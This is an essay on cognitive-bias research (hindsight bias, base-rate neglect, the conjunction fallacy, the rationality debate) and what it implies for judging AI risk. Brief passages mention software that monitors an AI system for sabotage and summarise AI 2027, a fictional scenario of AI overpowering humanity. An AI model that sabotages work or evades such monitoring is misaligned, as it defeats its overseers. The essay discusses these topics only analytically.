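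People who know how a war ended may have a sensible reason for giving that outcome a higher probability, since the result is some evidence of which side was stronger. Fischhoff's second experiment addressed this by asking people to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. They still gave the reported outcome too high a probability. In a third experiment, people who knew the ending overestimated how likely it would have seemed to others who did not. Fischhoff (1975) wrote in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* that the judges were "largely unaware" of how knowing the outcome had changed their perceptions.

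FORRT's entry for *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three replications, one successful and two failed. The two failures may be the same study entered twice, because both test for a link between hindsight bias and symptoms of depression, and the sentences reporting the main result are almost identical. If so, the record contains one success and one failure, and the important comparison is between these two attempts to replicate Fischhoff's second experiment.

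Chen and colleagues replicated hindsight bias in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. They also repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Seda and colleagues did not replicate the bias in *Hindsight Bias* (2025). They tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with an effect of 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons.

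These effects differ greatly in size. If we pick at random one person who knows the outcome and one who does not, an effect of 0.60 means the first person will give that outcome the higher probability about 66 times in 100. With an effect of 0.12, this would happen about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

Sample size does not explain the difference well. If Seda and colleagues divided their participants evenly among five groups, each had about 86 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.60 more than nine times in ten. The margin of error in their abstract, 0.07 to 0.37, is probably a misprint, since it is not centred on 0.12 and excludes zero even though they report no difference. Its upper end is still well below 0.60. The two averages may cover different sets of comparisons, which would account for part of the gap.

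The instruction to ignore the outcome could also matter, because the experiment depends on how people understand it. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome first gave it a probability of 59 per cent, then lowered it to 49 per cent when asked to judge as if it had not yet happened. People can apparently set an outcome aside under some conditions, so a clearer wording, perhaps produced by translation, might shrink the effect. Nobody seems to have tested this guess. Culture alone is a less likely explanation, because in Many Labs 2 the size of a result depended more on which effect was being tested than on where the participants lived.

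Researchers also use the name "hindsight bias" for several effects that need not occur together. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people showed the usual bias of remembering their earlier expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been. Yet they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable after it happened than before. An argument about blame depends on people overrating how foreseeable a disaster was, which experiments on memory don't establish.

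Hindsight bias probably exists. The larger replication found it in two designs, and Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), describes evidence from many experimental and real-world settings. However, Fischhoff is a founder of the field, and the literature he reviews favours positive results, so his retrospective is not neutral evidence. The effect can also range from 0.12 to 0.60, which is too wide a range to support a precise correction.

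### The cost of preventing a disaster

Yudkowsky used hindsight bias to argue that people underestimate what it costs to prevent disasters. His example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal lost its flexibility in the cold. There had been warning signs about the seals, but nobody knew beforehand which warning would prove fatal. To be safe, NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious, which would have cost far more than fixing the seals, the only repair that seemed necessary in hindsight. By the same reasoning, after an AI accident people will pick out the one warning that came true, demand a fix for that fault, and stay unprepared for the next one.

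He supported this with an experiment based on a real lawsuit over a flood. Participants had to decide whether a city should have taken precautions. The instructions said it should have if the chance of a flood was above 10 per cent. Among participants who had only the information the city had, 76 per cent thought a flood was too unlikely to require precautions. Among those who also knew that a flood had happened, 57 per cent found the city negligent. This experiment is closer to the argument than the one about a war in Nepal, because participants were judging what someone ought to have done.

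Most of the Challenger argument holds without the bias. Suppose managers had 40 warnings that looked equally serious, and each would have cost a million dollars to resolve. Preventing the disaster would then have cost 40 million dollars, not one million, whatever anyone thought afterwards. The argument depends on how many such warnings there were, which would have to be checked in NASA's records. The psychology explained only why critics forget the other 39. For AI, the equivalent record would be a list of the warnings a company had before an accident and how serious each one looked at the time.

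Without such a record, hindsight bias can become an excuse. Yudkowsky made the same argument about the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a commenter objected that hindsight is sometimes right and some failures were avoidable. Another wrote that the officials responsible for preventing terrorism had worried about a very similar attack and their superiors had ignored them. Someone replied by asking which 50 other things those officials had worried about. These are questions of fact that an experiment on hindsight cannot answer. The conclusion that caution is expensive also doesn't favour one side in the debate over AI, since it could justify a larger safety budget or a decision that the precautions cost too much.

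Telling people about the bias does not seem to help. In the flood experiment, another group received an explicit warning against hindsight, and 56 per cent of them still found the city negligent. Yudkowsky's remedy was to write predictions down in advance. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 paper in which Hartmut Blank and colleagues point out that researchers have taken for granted their own hindsight bias about their predictions. Even if researchers turn out not to have this bias, an AI company that records its warnings and their estimated probabilities before releasing a system will have something better than memory to consult after an accident.

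## Judging whether an effect is an error and whether experts share it

An experiment can give the same result every time without showing that people are making a mistake. Basketball players and coaches have long believed in the hot hand, the idea that a player who has just scored several times is more likely than usual to score again. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this belief with 26 players from Cornell University, who took 100 shots each. They reasoned that without a hot hand, players who had just hit three in a row would miss the next shot as often as they hit it. They found this pattern for every player but one, and concluded that the hot hand was an illusion. Coaches refused to accept this, which some behavioural economists took as a sign of how powerful the illusion was.

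The coaches had a point. The economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo later showed that the 1985 study had used the wrong standard, as Gigerenzer (2018) explains in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*. If a player who hits half his shots purely by chance takes four shots, there are 16 equally likely sequences of hits (H) and misses (M). In six of them, at least one shot follows two hits in a row.

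| Sequence | Shots that follow two hits | Share that hit |
|---|---|---|
| HHHH | hit, hit | 100% |
| HHHM | hit, miss | 50% |
| HHMH | miss | 0% |
| HHMM | miss | 0% |
| MHHH | hit | 100% |
| MHHM | miss | 0% |

The last column averages 42 per cent, not 50, because each sequence counts once, so the two hits in HHHH carry no more weight than the single miss in HHMM. A player with no hot hand should appear to do worse after a run of hits, and one who scores 50 per cent after such a run is doing better than chance. The gap shrinks as the number of shots grows, but it is still there at 100 shots. Measured against the corrected standard, the Cornell data showed that a hot hand added about 11 percentage points. An exact replication of the 1985 study would probably have repeated its mistake.

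Gigerenzer uses the term "bias bias" for researchers' tendency to see systematic errors where there are only random errors or none. His case for ecological rationality depends on showing that people often have good reasons for answers that psychologists have marked wrong.

### What people take the question to mean

Most people think a tossed coin is more likely to produce two heads and then a tail (HHT) than three heads (HHH). Psychologists have called this a fallacy because the two are equally likely in exactly three tosses. In longer series, though, HHT is more likely to appear at least once. With four tosses, it appears in 4 of the 16 possible sequences, while HHH appears in only 3. In 20 tosses, the chance of seeing HHHT at least once is about 75 per cent, against about 50 per cent for HHHH. People usually see short runs inside longer ones, so their intuition fits what they have seen.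 Gigerenzer still counts it as an error when a gambler who has just seen three heads thinks a tail is now more likely.

The wording of a question can also convey information beyond its literal meaning. More patients agree to an operation when a doctor tells them that 90 per cent of patients are alive five years later than when the doctor says 10 per cent are dead. Many researchers treat this difference as irrational because the two statements are logically equivalent, but patients also want to know how many people survive without the operation, and the doctor's wording can hint at that. In one experiment, when fewer patients survived without surgery, between 80 and 94 per cent of speakers described the surgery in terms of survival. A patient who hears the positive wording as a recommendation will therefore often be right. In a questionnaire, the wording provides no such information because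 the experimenter assigns it at random, but the person answering has no particular reason to suspect that.

### Percentages and natural frequencies

The format of a question can make it much harder than it needs to be. Suppose that 1 per cent of women screened at the age of 40 have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 per cent of the women who have it, and also for 9.6 per cent of those who do not. If a woman tests positive, what is the chance that she has cancer? Most people's answers are far too high, and some people simply repeat the 80 per cent. Bayes' rule gives:

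(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 ÷ 0.103 = about 7.8 per cent

The mistake is called base-rate neglect because people give too little weight to how rare the disease is. The same problem can be stated in whole numbers. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again about 7.8 per cent. Gigerenzer calls such counts natural frequencies because people meet them when they learn from experience, one case at a time. They are easier to use because they already take the rarity of the disease into account. The same arithmetic applies to software that watches an AI system for sabotage. If 10 in every 1,000 actions were sabotage and the software had the error rates of this test, 95 of its 103 alarms would be false.

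Restating a probability problem as counts can make a large difference to how many people solve it. Samuels, Stich and Bishop, in *Ending the Rationality Wars*, describe a similar problem that researchers gave to staff and students at Harvard Medical School. One person in 1,000 had the disease, and 5 per cent of healthy people tested positive. The chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is then about 2 per cent, but only 18 per cent of the group came close to that answer, and 45 per cent answered 95 per cent. When Leda Cosmides and John Tooby gave a different group the problem as counts, 76 per cent solved it. Training also helps. Gigerenzer reports that 21 per cent of 160 gynaecologists could interpret a positive mammogram correctly from percentages, and 87 per cent could after learning to turn percentages into counts. Students who took a two-hour course improved from 10 per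 cent correct to 90 per cent, and did just as well three months later.

These results are good evidence against the idea that biases are as hard to correct as visual illusions, but they do not show that the original answers were reasonable. A doctor who tells a patient she almost certainly has cancer when the chance is 8 per cent has made a serious error, even if a clearer leaflet would have prevented it.

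Counts also help some people less than others. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave students in Nairobi the mammogram problem and a similar one about car accidents. Only 11 per cent of answers were roughly correct when the problems used percentages, and 26 per cent when they used counts and a diagram. The second figure may be low partly because the question asked how many of 100 women with positive tests would have cancer, so students had to convert 8 out of 103 into a number out of 100. Cosmides and Tooby let people answer with two counts, which avoided this step.

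### Simple rules and scarce data

Gigerenzer also argues that a biased method can be the better one. Collins, in *The Behavioural Economics Guide 2016 (with an intro by Gerd Gigerenzer)*, quotes him as writing that "a certain amount of bias can assist in making better decisions". Here bias has its statistical meaning, which is how far a method's estimates are from the truth on average. A method can also go wrong because its estimates jump about from one small sample to the next, and its total error combines the two:

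average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a bus company opens a new route and wants to know the average journey time. Individual journeys vary with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. One manager uses the average of the journeys so far, an estimate with no bias and a variance of 100 divided by the number of journeys. Another assumes that the new route takes as long as the old one, which is wrong by 3 minutes, so her squared error is always 9. After five journeys the average has an expected squared error of 20, so the crude assumption is better. The average becomes better from the twelfth journey, and after 100 journeys its expected squared error is 1.

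The assumption did well because it was nearly right. If it had been wrong by 10 minutes, the average would have become more accurate on the second journey. A simple rule therefore needs to suit its environment, and the purpose of Gigerenzer's research is to find such matches. In *The rationality wars*, a later personal reflection, he describes this work as modelling the shortcuts people use and identifying where those shortcuts succeed, including in games such as chess that are too complex to calculate fully.

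### The case for calling them errors

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen went further than Gigerenzer. In *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981), he argued that no experiment could show ordinary people to be irrational. He thought the standards of good reasoning come from people's own considered intuitions, much as the grammar of English comes from what its speakers accept. Speakers sometimes make mistakes, but they can't all be wrong about their own grammar. He therefore attributed wrong answers to slips, ignorance or misleading questions. *The Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the article with 29 commentaries, including replies from Kahneman and Tversky.

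Cohen's comparison works better for grammar than for chance. Most students got Tversky and Kahneman's question about the two hospitals wrong, and counting the births would show their answer was wrong even if every English speaker agreed with it.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, made a similar point against Gigerenzer. He argued in the early 1990s that biases in probability judgements were not errors, because some statisticians define probability as a long-run frequency. A single event has no probability under that definition, so nobody can get it wrong. Kahneman and Tversky replied that only 2 of the 12 biases in their 1974 paper involved the probability of single events. Many of the others concerned quantities that anyone could look up, such as the number of African countries in the United Nations.

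They also defended standards for judging the probability of single events. Someone who gives a 99 per cent chance both to an event happening and to it not happening has made a mistake on any view. Most people would call the claim that a person is more likely to die within a week than within a year false, not meaningless. A patient has grounds for complaint if a surgeon says he is "99 per cent confident" but is right only 75 per cent of the time when he says this.

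Counting cases did not always remove the bias either. In an experiment by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower, people diagnosed 250 imaginary patients from their symptoms and learned the right answer after each one, which should have made the frequencies easy to learn. One disease was three times as common as the other. Yet when people later estimated how often patients with a given symptom had the rare disease, they answered as if the two diseases were equally common. For example, if a symptom is twice as frequent in the rare disease as in the common one, 40 per cent of patients with the symptom have the rare disease, but someone who treated the diseases as equally common would estimate 67 per cent.

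Kahneman and Tversky conceded that people do not ignore base rates but generally give them too little weight, which is a smaller effect than their engineers-and-lawyers experiment suggested. They agreed that people make fewer errors when problems are stated as counts, and had reported this for the conjunction fallacy in 1983. They argued that counts make it easier to see that one group is part of another, so the improvement doesn't require a special human talent for frequencies.

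### How much of the dispute is left

Samuels and colleagues think most of this quarrel was about rhetoric. Supporters of the heuristics-and-biases programme sometimes wrote as if people had no sound way of handling probability, and their critics wrote as if the errors disappeared. The claims each side could support with evidence are compatible. People often go wrong on problems of chance, mental shortcuts explain many of those errors, and people do much better when the information comes in a suitable form. A real disagreement about standards remains, because someone who thinks single events have no probabilities will not count an answer about the probability of a single event as wrong.

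Another attempt at reconciliation, resource rationality, changes the standard to whether people make the best use of limited time and mental effort. On this view, it is reasonable to stop thinking once the expected improvement no longer justifies the extra time and effort, even if the answer is still a little biased. Falk Lieder and colleagues use this idea to explain anchoring. In their model, people start from a number they have just seen and adjust it until further adjustment isn't worth the effort. Researchers can test the model's prediction that people should show less bias when a correct answer earns them more.

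### Judging AI risk without feedback

Mental shortcuts are hardest to defend where people have had no relevant experience to learn from. Coaches have watched thousands of shots, and doctors eventually learn which patients had cancer, but nobody has seen a series of AI catastrophes and near misses and learned what usually precedes them. Someone worried about AI can therefore rightly say that most people's calm comes from experience of ordinary dangers and is no guide to the risk from AI. A sceptic can rightly reply that safety researchers' alarm is not based on any better experience.

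Gigerenzer's strongest evidence that biases do little harm also depends on feedback. He cites a review in which he, Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig looked for signs that inconsistent choices make people poorer, sicker or unhappier, and found very few. In more than 1,000 studies, people had reversed their preferences depending on how the experimenter asked for them. When people got financial feedback, or others could trade against them for profit, the reversals and their costs largely disappeared. That is reassuring about shopping and investment, where people can lose a little money and learn from it, but nobody could learn from human extinction. Gigerenzer also points out that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is none.

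He would apply the usual theory of rational choice only where people know all the possible outcomes, as in roulette. Where they don't, which he calls uncertainty, he thinks simple rules may work better. AI is clearly a case of uncertainty. A sceptic might therefore adopt the rule "predictions of doom fail", and a worried person the rule "don't build what you can't control". Either could do better than an elaborate forecast with 20 guessed inputs, as the bus manager's assumption did. But the manager could find out how wrong her assumption was by running more buses. With AI, nobody knows how biased either rule is, so calling one a good heuristic doesn't settle whether to rely on it.

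Estimates of AI risk can still be checked for consistency. Anyone who gives AI a higher chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030 than before 2040 is inconsistent, since the longer period includes the shorter one. Forecasters can also test themselves on questions that will soon have answers, such as what next year's models will be able to do. A good record on those questions would be some evidence of sound judgement, though it would not show that the same person can estimate the chance of extinction. A critic who says that people are biased about AI risk should therefore point to an inconsistency or a record of failed forecasts.

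### Whether high stakes remove biases

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that people in these experiments are simply careless because nothing depends on their answers. He wrote that they don't make mistakes on purpose and would not know how to do better even if the survival of humanity depended on it. His main evidence was the study in China that offered three months' salary.

Enke and colleagues have since tested the claim more thoroughly, with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Everyone first answered two questions for a fixed payment. They then answered two questions on a different bias, with a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 if one of these two answers, chosen at random, was correct. The larger bonus was more than a typical participant's monthly income. The experiment covered base-rate neglect, anchoring, trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, and a logic puzzle about cards.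 In the puzzle, four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and the player must choose which to turn over to find out whether every card with an even number is green on the other side. The correct choice is 8 and brown. In a second version with the same logic, the player checks that nobody under 18 is drinking alcohol in a bar.

| Task | Correct with $1.30 bonus | Correct with $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|
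| Trick questions | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, as percentages | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, as counts with a diagram | 25% | 33% |
| Card puzzle, numbers and colours | 19% | 14% |
| Card puzzle, drinking age | 59% | 62% |

Only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically significant. The larger bonus did not reduce anchoring either. Students tried harder, spending about 40 per cent longer on each question. The experiment could have missed moderate benefits, since the data are compatible with improvements of up to 18 percentage points on the base-rate problem with counts. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that carelessness does not explain most of these errors. The 68 researchers and students of experimental economics who forecast the results expected performance to improve by about a quarter with the small bonus and by another quarter with the large one.

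Enke and colleagues treat the anchoring result as evidence against Lieder's model, and their other figures raise a similar problem for resource rationality. Across the tasks, each extra minute of thought was associated with about one more percentage point of accuracy. If the extra thought caused the improvement, a minute was worth about 65 cents to someone playing for $130, after allowing for the random choice of question. A student earning the typical $120 for 160 hours of work a month would need 52 minutes to earn that much. Yet students playing for the large bonus spent only about 72 seconds longer on each question. Perhaps they thought more effort wouldn't help, and for many of them it might not have, because they lacked a method for solving the problem.

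This supports Yudkowsky's claim about a person working alone, but organisations can respond to high stakes by taking months over a decision, hiring a statistician or changing how they word the question. Rewriting the card puzzle as a check on drinkers raised the share of correct answers from 14 to 57 per cent across all the levels of payment, a much larger increase than offering a month's income produced. To improve judgements about danger, an AI company would probably gain more from training its staff and presenting evidence clearly than from reminding them how much is at stake.

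### Whether experts do better

Experience in a field does not reliably protect people from these errors. The Harvard group and the gynaecologists worked in medicine, and most of them could not interpret a test result given in percentages. In another study, described by Yudkowsky, doctors examined 1,531 patients with coughs. When the doctors were most confident of pneumonia, they put the chance at 88 per cent on average, but fewer than 20 per cent of those patients had it. A doctor may have good reason to exaggerate, since missing pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, but anyone who used the 88 per cent as a probability would be badly misled.

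In the other study, seven leading engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of including the true height, and all seven missed. If the ranges had been well judged and the engineers' errors independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. But all seven were judging the same embankment, so one unusual bed of clay could have thrown off every prediction, which makes the result closer to one failure than to seven.

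Experts sometimes show a larger effect than students. Gigerenzer mentions a study in which experienced American intelligence officers responded more strongly than college students to how a choice was worded. The researchers called this a surprising form of irrationality, but Gigerenzer suggests that paying attention to how people phrase things is a kind of intelligence. Officers might well acquire that skill at work, but nobody can tell from the size of the effect whether it helped or harmed their decisions.

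AI researchers are experts in what their work has given them practice in judging. They find out within weeks or months whether a new training method improves a model, so their intuitions about that deserve some trust, as the coaches' intuitions about shooting did. They get much less practice in predicting how companies, governments and criminals will use the model, and none in predicting extinction. This limits the authority of a researcher who dismisses the danger as much as that of one who thinks catastrophe is likely. Either may still have a good argument, which other people can examine without relying on the researcher's intuition.

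## The conjunction fallacy and detailed accounts of AI catastrophe

A story can never be more probable than a shorter version that leaves some of its details out. In probability theory this is the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Someone commits the conjunction fallacy by judging a combination of two events more probable than one of the events alone. This is an error because, for example, if 30 days a year are both rainy and windy, at least 30 are rainy. People who worry about AI accuse their opponents of trusting reassurances that require too many things to go right. Sceptics reply that accounts of AI catastrophe have just as many steps.

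### Linda, the dice and the diplomats

The best-known test of the conjunction fallacy uses an imaginary woman called Linda. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent chose it. Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging by resemblance, since feminism makes the bank teller sound more like Linda.

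Another experiment used a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if that sequence turned up in 20 rolls. The two main options were RGRRR and GRGRRR. The second is the first with an extra green in front, so anyone who bets on the shorter sequence wins whenever the longer one appears, and sometimes when it doesn't. The shorter sequence has about a 12.5 per cent chance of appearing and the longer one about 8 per cent. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer one, perhaps because the extra green made it look more typical of a mostly green die.

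The experiment closest to AI forecasting took place in July 1982 at a congress in Istanbul, with 115 participants who were mostly professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14 per cent. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations, and their average answer was 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high.

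At least one of those averages must be wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. The second group may have found the story too convincing, or the first may have failed to think of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that people overestimate the likelihood of events that fit a familiar picture, underestimate the likelihood of events that don't, or do both.

### Whether people misread the question

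In 2006 Yudkowsky posted a draft of his passage on the fallacy to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Richard Loosemore replied in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (2006) that people who hear these two options in ordinary conversation take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. On that reading the two options don't overlap, so choosing the feminist bank teller doesn't break the rules of probability.

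Tversky and Kahneman had already tried several ways of ruling this out.

| Version of the question | People | Share who made the error |
|---|---|---|
| Linda: choose the more probable statement | 142 students | 85% |
| Linda: rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 119 students | 82% |
| Linda: "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 students | 57% |
| Linda: choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 students | 56% |
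| Linda: rate each, after several statistics courses | 64 graduate students | 36% |
| Patients: rank symptoms by probability | 103 doctors | 91% |

The doctors' answers are the hardest to explain as a misreading. One problem described a woman with a blood clot in the lung. The doctors ranked her as less likely to have partial paralysis, an unusual symptom in such cases, than to have both partial paralysis and shortness of breath, a typical one. The instructions reminded them that a patient could have several of the symptoms. The researchers later asked 62 doctors how they had read the problem, and 60 said they had assumed the patient could have other symptoms besides the one listed. When the researchers showed another 24 doctors their mistakes, most were surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

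For Linda, the clearer "whether or not" wording reduced the error rate from 85 to 57 per cent, so misreading may explain part of the original result. Some people may also have misunderstood "probable", but the instructions for the dice bet didn't use the word. Sides, Osherson and colleagues used bets and unambiguous sentences in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, and found the fallacy as often with bets as with questions about probability. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson worded their bets to discourage Loosemore's reading and still found frequent errors. The argument over what people understand by "and" was still going on in 2012, when Tentori answered another round of criticism in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*.

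*Debating the conjunction fallacy* (Collins, 2019) quotes a further reply from Yudkowsky. He wrote that most bank tellers are not active feminists, so people should still judge "bank teller" more likely than "feminist bank teller" even if they take "bank teller" to exclude feminists. This is a weak argument, because Linda isn't like most bank tellers. If 6 of every 10 bank tellers like her were feminists, people who read the question Loosemore's way would be right to judge "feminist bank teller" more likely.

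Loosemore also discussed an experiment that his first objection could not explain, because each person saw only one version. One group of students gave a 2.2 per cent chance to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group gave a 3.1 per cent chance to a Californian earthquake that would cause such a flood. He suggested, as an untested alternative, that it had never occurred to the first group that an earthquake could cause a flood. If so, the two groups' estimates are still inconsistent, but the mistake was the first group's failure of imagination. The same could be true of the analysts in Istanbul.

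### Counts, payment and discussion

The fallacy becomes much less common when people think about a definite number of cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. In 65 per cent of answers, the second figure was wrongly higher than the first. When the question described 100 men and asked how many were in each group, the error rate fell to 25 per cent. It fell to 11 per cent when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55.

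*On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2010) tested whether payment and discussion had similar effects on the Linda problem. Students at a Californian university answered alone or after discussing it in pairs or threes. Some received $4 for a correct answer, and the others received $2 whatever they answered.

| Students who chose the feminist bank teller | No reward for being right | $4 for being right |
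|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
| In pairs | 48% | 13% |
| In threes | 26% | 10% |

They concluded that the fallacy was of no serious concern for economics, because people usually consult others before making important decisions. The effect of payment is hard to interpret, because the students who could earn $4 also learned that the question had a correct answer, which may have warned them that it was a puzzle. Enke and colleagues found that much larger rewards helped little on most of their tasks, so the warning may have mattered more than the money.

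The effect of discussion is clearer, though groups did not do as well as they could have. If anyone who saw the right answer always convinced the others, a group of three would fail only when all three members would have failed alone. For unpaid students, the chance of that is 0.58³, or about 20 per cent, but 26 per cent of groups failed. Small changes to the description also mattered. When Charness and colleagues left out the word "single", the error rate among unpaid students working alone was 36 per cent instead of 58.

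A team at an AI company would therefore probably notice the problem if it compared two forecasts side by side and one included the other. However, people rarely see forecasts in such pairs. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that a doctor or political analyst usually considers one event at a time, as the two groups in Istanbul did.

### An experiment by opponents, and its replication

In 2001 Daniel Kahneman and one of his critics, Ralph Hertwig, tested their disagreement in an adversarial collaboration, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They asked people to imagine 100 people like Linda and estimate how many were bank tellers, or how many were "bank tellers and feminists". Hertwig thought people might take this phrase to mean the two groups added together, much as "doctors and nurses" usually includes people who are only one or the other. He predicted that "bank tellers and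 are feminists" would remove the conjunction effect, and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. They also asked about Republicans and artists, using a second character, James, a rebellious college dropout from an artistic family.

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with 1,032 Americans (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, 2021). Each person judged both characters but saw only one description of each. The table shows the average estimates out of 100.

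| | Bank tellers | "and feminists" | "and are feminists" | Republicans | "and artists" | "and are artists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, first experiment | 25 | 40 | 40 | 29 | 33 | 32 |
| 2001, second experiment | 21 | 30 | 22 | 20 | 43 | 20 |
| 2001, third experiment | 14 | 26 | 23 | 13 | 23 | 21 |
| 2021 replication | 10 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 15 | 16 |

Hertwig's prediction was correct in the second experiment, where "and are" removed the effect for both characters. The other two experiments, unlike the second, included unrelated filler questions, which may have led people to compare the descriptions. The replication left these out, so it was most like the second experiment, but this time Kahneman's prediction about Linda was correct. The effect was about half a standard deviation with either wording, so the ambiguity of "and" is an unlikely explanation. There was no effect for James,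 and the estimates for the combination were slightly lower than those for Republicans alone.

The added detail may have suited James less well. Participants estimated that 58 of 100 people like Linda were feminists but only 36 of 100 people like James were artists. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* lists the replication as "mixed", meaning that one character produced the effect and the other didn't.

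In his 2008 chapter Yudkowsky wrote that the fallacy had "survived all experimental tests meant to disprove it". In the post that Collins quotes, he added that so many people had questioned the finding that it "now ranks among the best replicated". He was right that misreading does not explain the whole effect. But by 2008 researchers had published an error rate of 11 per cent when the question used counts, and an experiment in which adding one verb removed the effect. The later evidence supports the more modest claim that the fallacy is real but its frequency depends heavily on the question. Tversky and Kahneman themselves said that they had built their problems to produce the error, so the results could not show how common it is in everyday life.

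### Why people make the error

Resemblance explains the original results well. When Tversky and Kahneman asked other students how closely Linda resembled each description, the average rankings had a 0.98 correlation with the rankings for probability. But other explanations also fit some of the data.

One explanation, which psychologists call the confirmation account, is that people judge how strongly the evidence supports a statement instead of how probable the statement is. For example, Linda's description might lower the chance that she is a bank teller from 2 to 1 per cent and raise the chance that she is a feminist bank teller from 0.2 to 0.7 per cent. The description would then support the second statement and count against the first, even though the first would still be more probable.

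Another explanation is relevance, since people expect a speaker to tell them something useful, and "feminist bank teller" gives more information about Linda than "bank teller" does. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that this could make the fallacy more tempting but doubted that it explained errors in bets and numerical estimates.

A third group of theories starts with random noise in people's estimates, which will sometimes lead them to rate the combination higher by accident, especially when the two probabilities are close. But noise that is equally likely to push an estimate up or down would produce the error at most half the time, so it cannot by itself explain an error rate of 85 per cent.

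Conjunction errors may not all have the same cause. Ludwin-Peery (2020), in *Limited Domain Structure for Conjunction Errors*, gave six problems from earlier research to 100 people online and then to 100 students. People who made large errors on one problem were hardly more likely to make large errors on another. One of the classic problems, about a runner called Peter, did not produce the fallacy in either group. In a further study of 200 students, errors on closely matched problems were often correlated, but no single factor explained the errors on all the problems.

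Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, found more of a connection. They compared problems about people with problems about poker chips. In one chip game, a player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag of ten chips, two of them blue, which gives a 20 per cent chance. The opposing team has two players, who must both draw blue, one from a bag with two blue chips out of ten and the other from a bag with eight out of ten. The team's chance is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 per cent, but some adults expect the team to win. In all three studies, adults who made more errors with chips also made more errors about people. Asking adults to think aloud reduced their errors about people but not about chips.

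The two kinds of error therefore seem to overlap only partly, so a person's answer to the Linda problem may not show how sensibly they would judge a forecast about AI. The Istanbul experiment is better evidence about forecasts, but its participants were predicting events a few months ahead.

### AI 2027 and the effect of detail

In 2025 a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a story about how AI might overpower humanity. It covers much of the period month by month. It includes a fictional American company called OpenBrain, Chinese spies who steal one of its models, and two endings, in one of which almost everyone dies. The conjunction rule limits how probable such a story can be. Suppose a reader picks out ten of its details and gives each an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones have come true. The chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, and for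 20 details it would be about 1 per cent.

In the blog post *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky invited readers to count the details that their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. His advice applies equally to people who expect AI 2027 to come true as written and to people who expect an equally detailed story in which AI cures every disease. But a low probability for the whole of AI 2027 does not make its ending improbable, because AI could kill everyone even if other details, such as spies stealing a model, never happened.

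Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but could be highly misleading as the main way of estimating its probability. Suppose someone reads AI 2027 and raises their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 2 per cent to 10. The details may have misled them, but they may also have learned of a danger they had overlooked, just as the analysts in Istanbul who saw only the plain question may have overlooked the possibility of a Russian invasion of Poland.

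He can find out by removing a detail and seeing whether his estimate changes. If he would still say 10 per cent without the spies, they were not the reason for the increase. If he would go back to 2 per cent, he should ask why an AI catastrophe depends so much on one theft. He could also list several other ways AI might cause a catastrophe. His estimate for an AI catastrophe of any kind must be at least as high as his estimate for the most likely of them.

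Vivid details can distort spending as well as estimates. Yudkowsky described a study of American business students who were about to travel to Bangkok. Separate groups of students would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights, and only $7.44 for the whole trip, including the flights. By analogy, a government might spend more to protect AI models from Chinese spies than from thieves of every kind, although the broader protection would be worth more.

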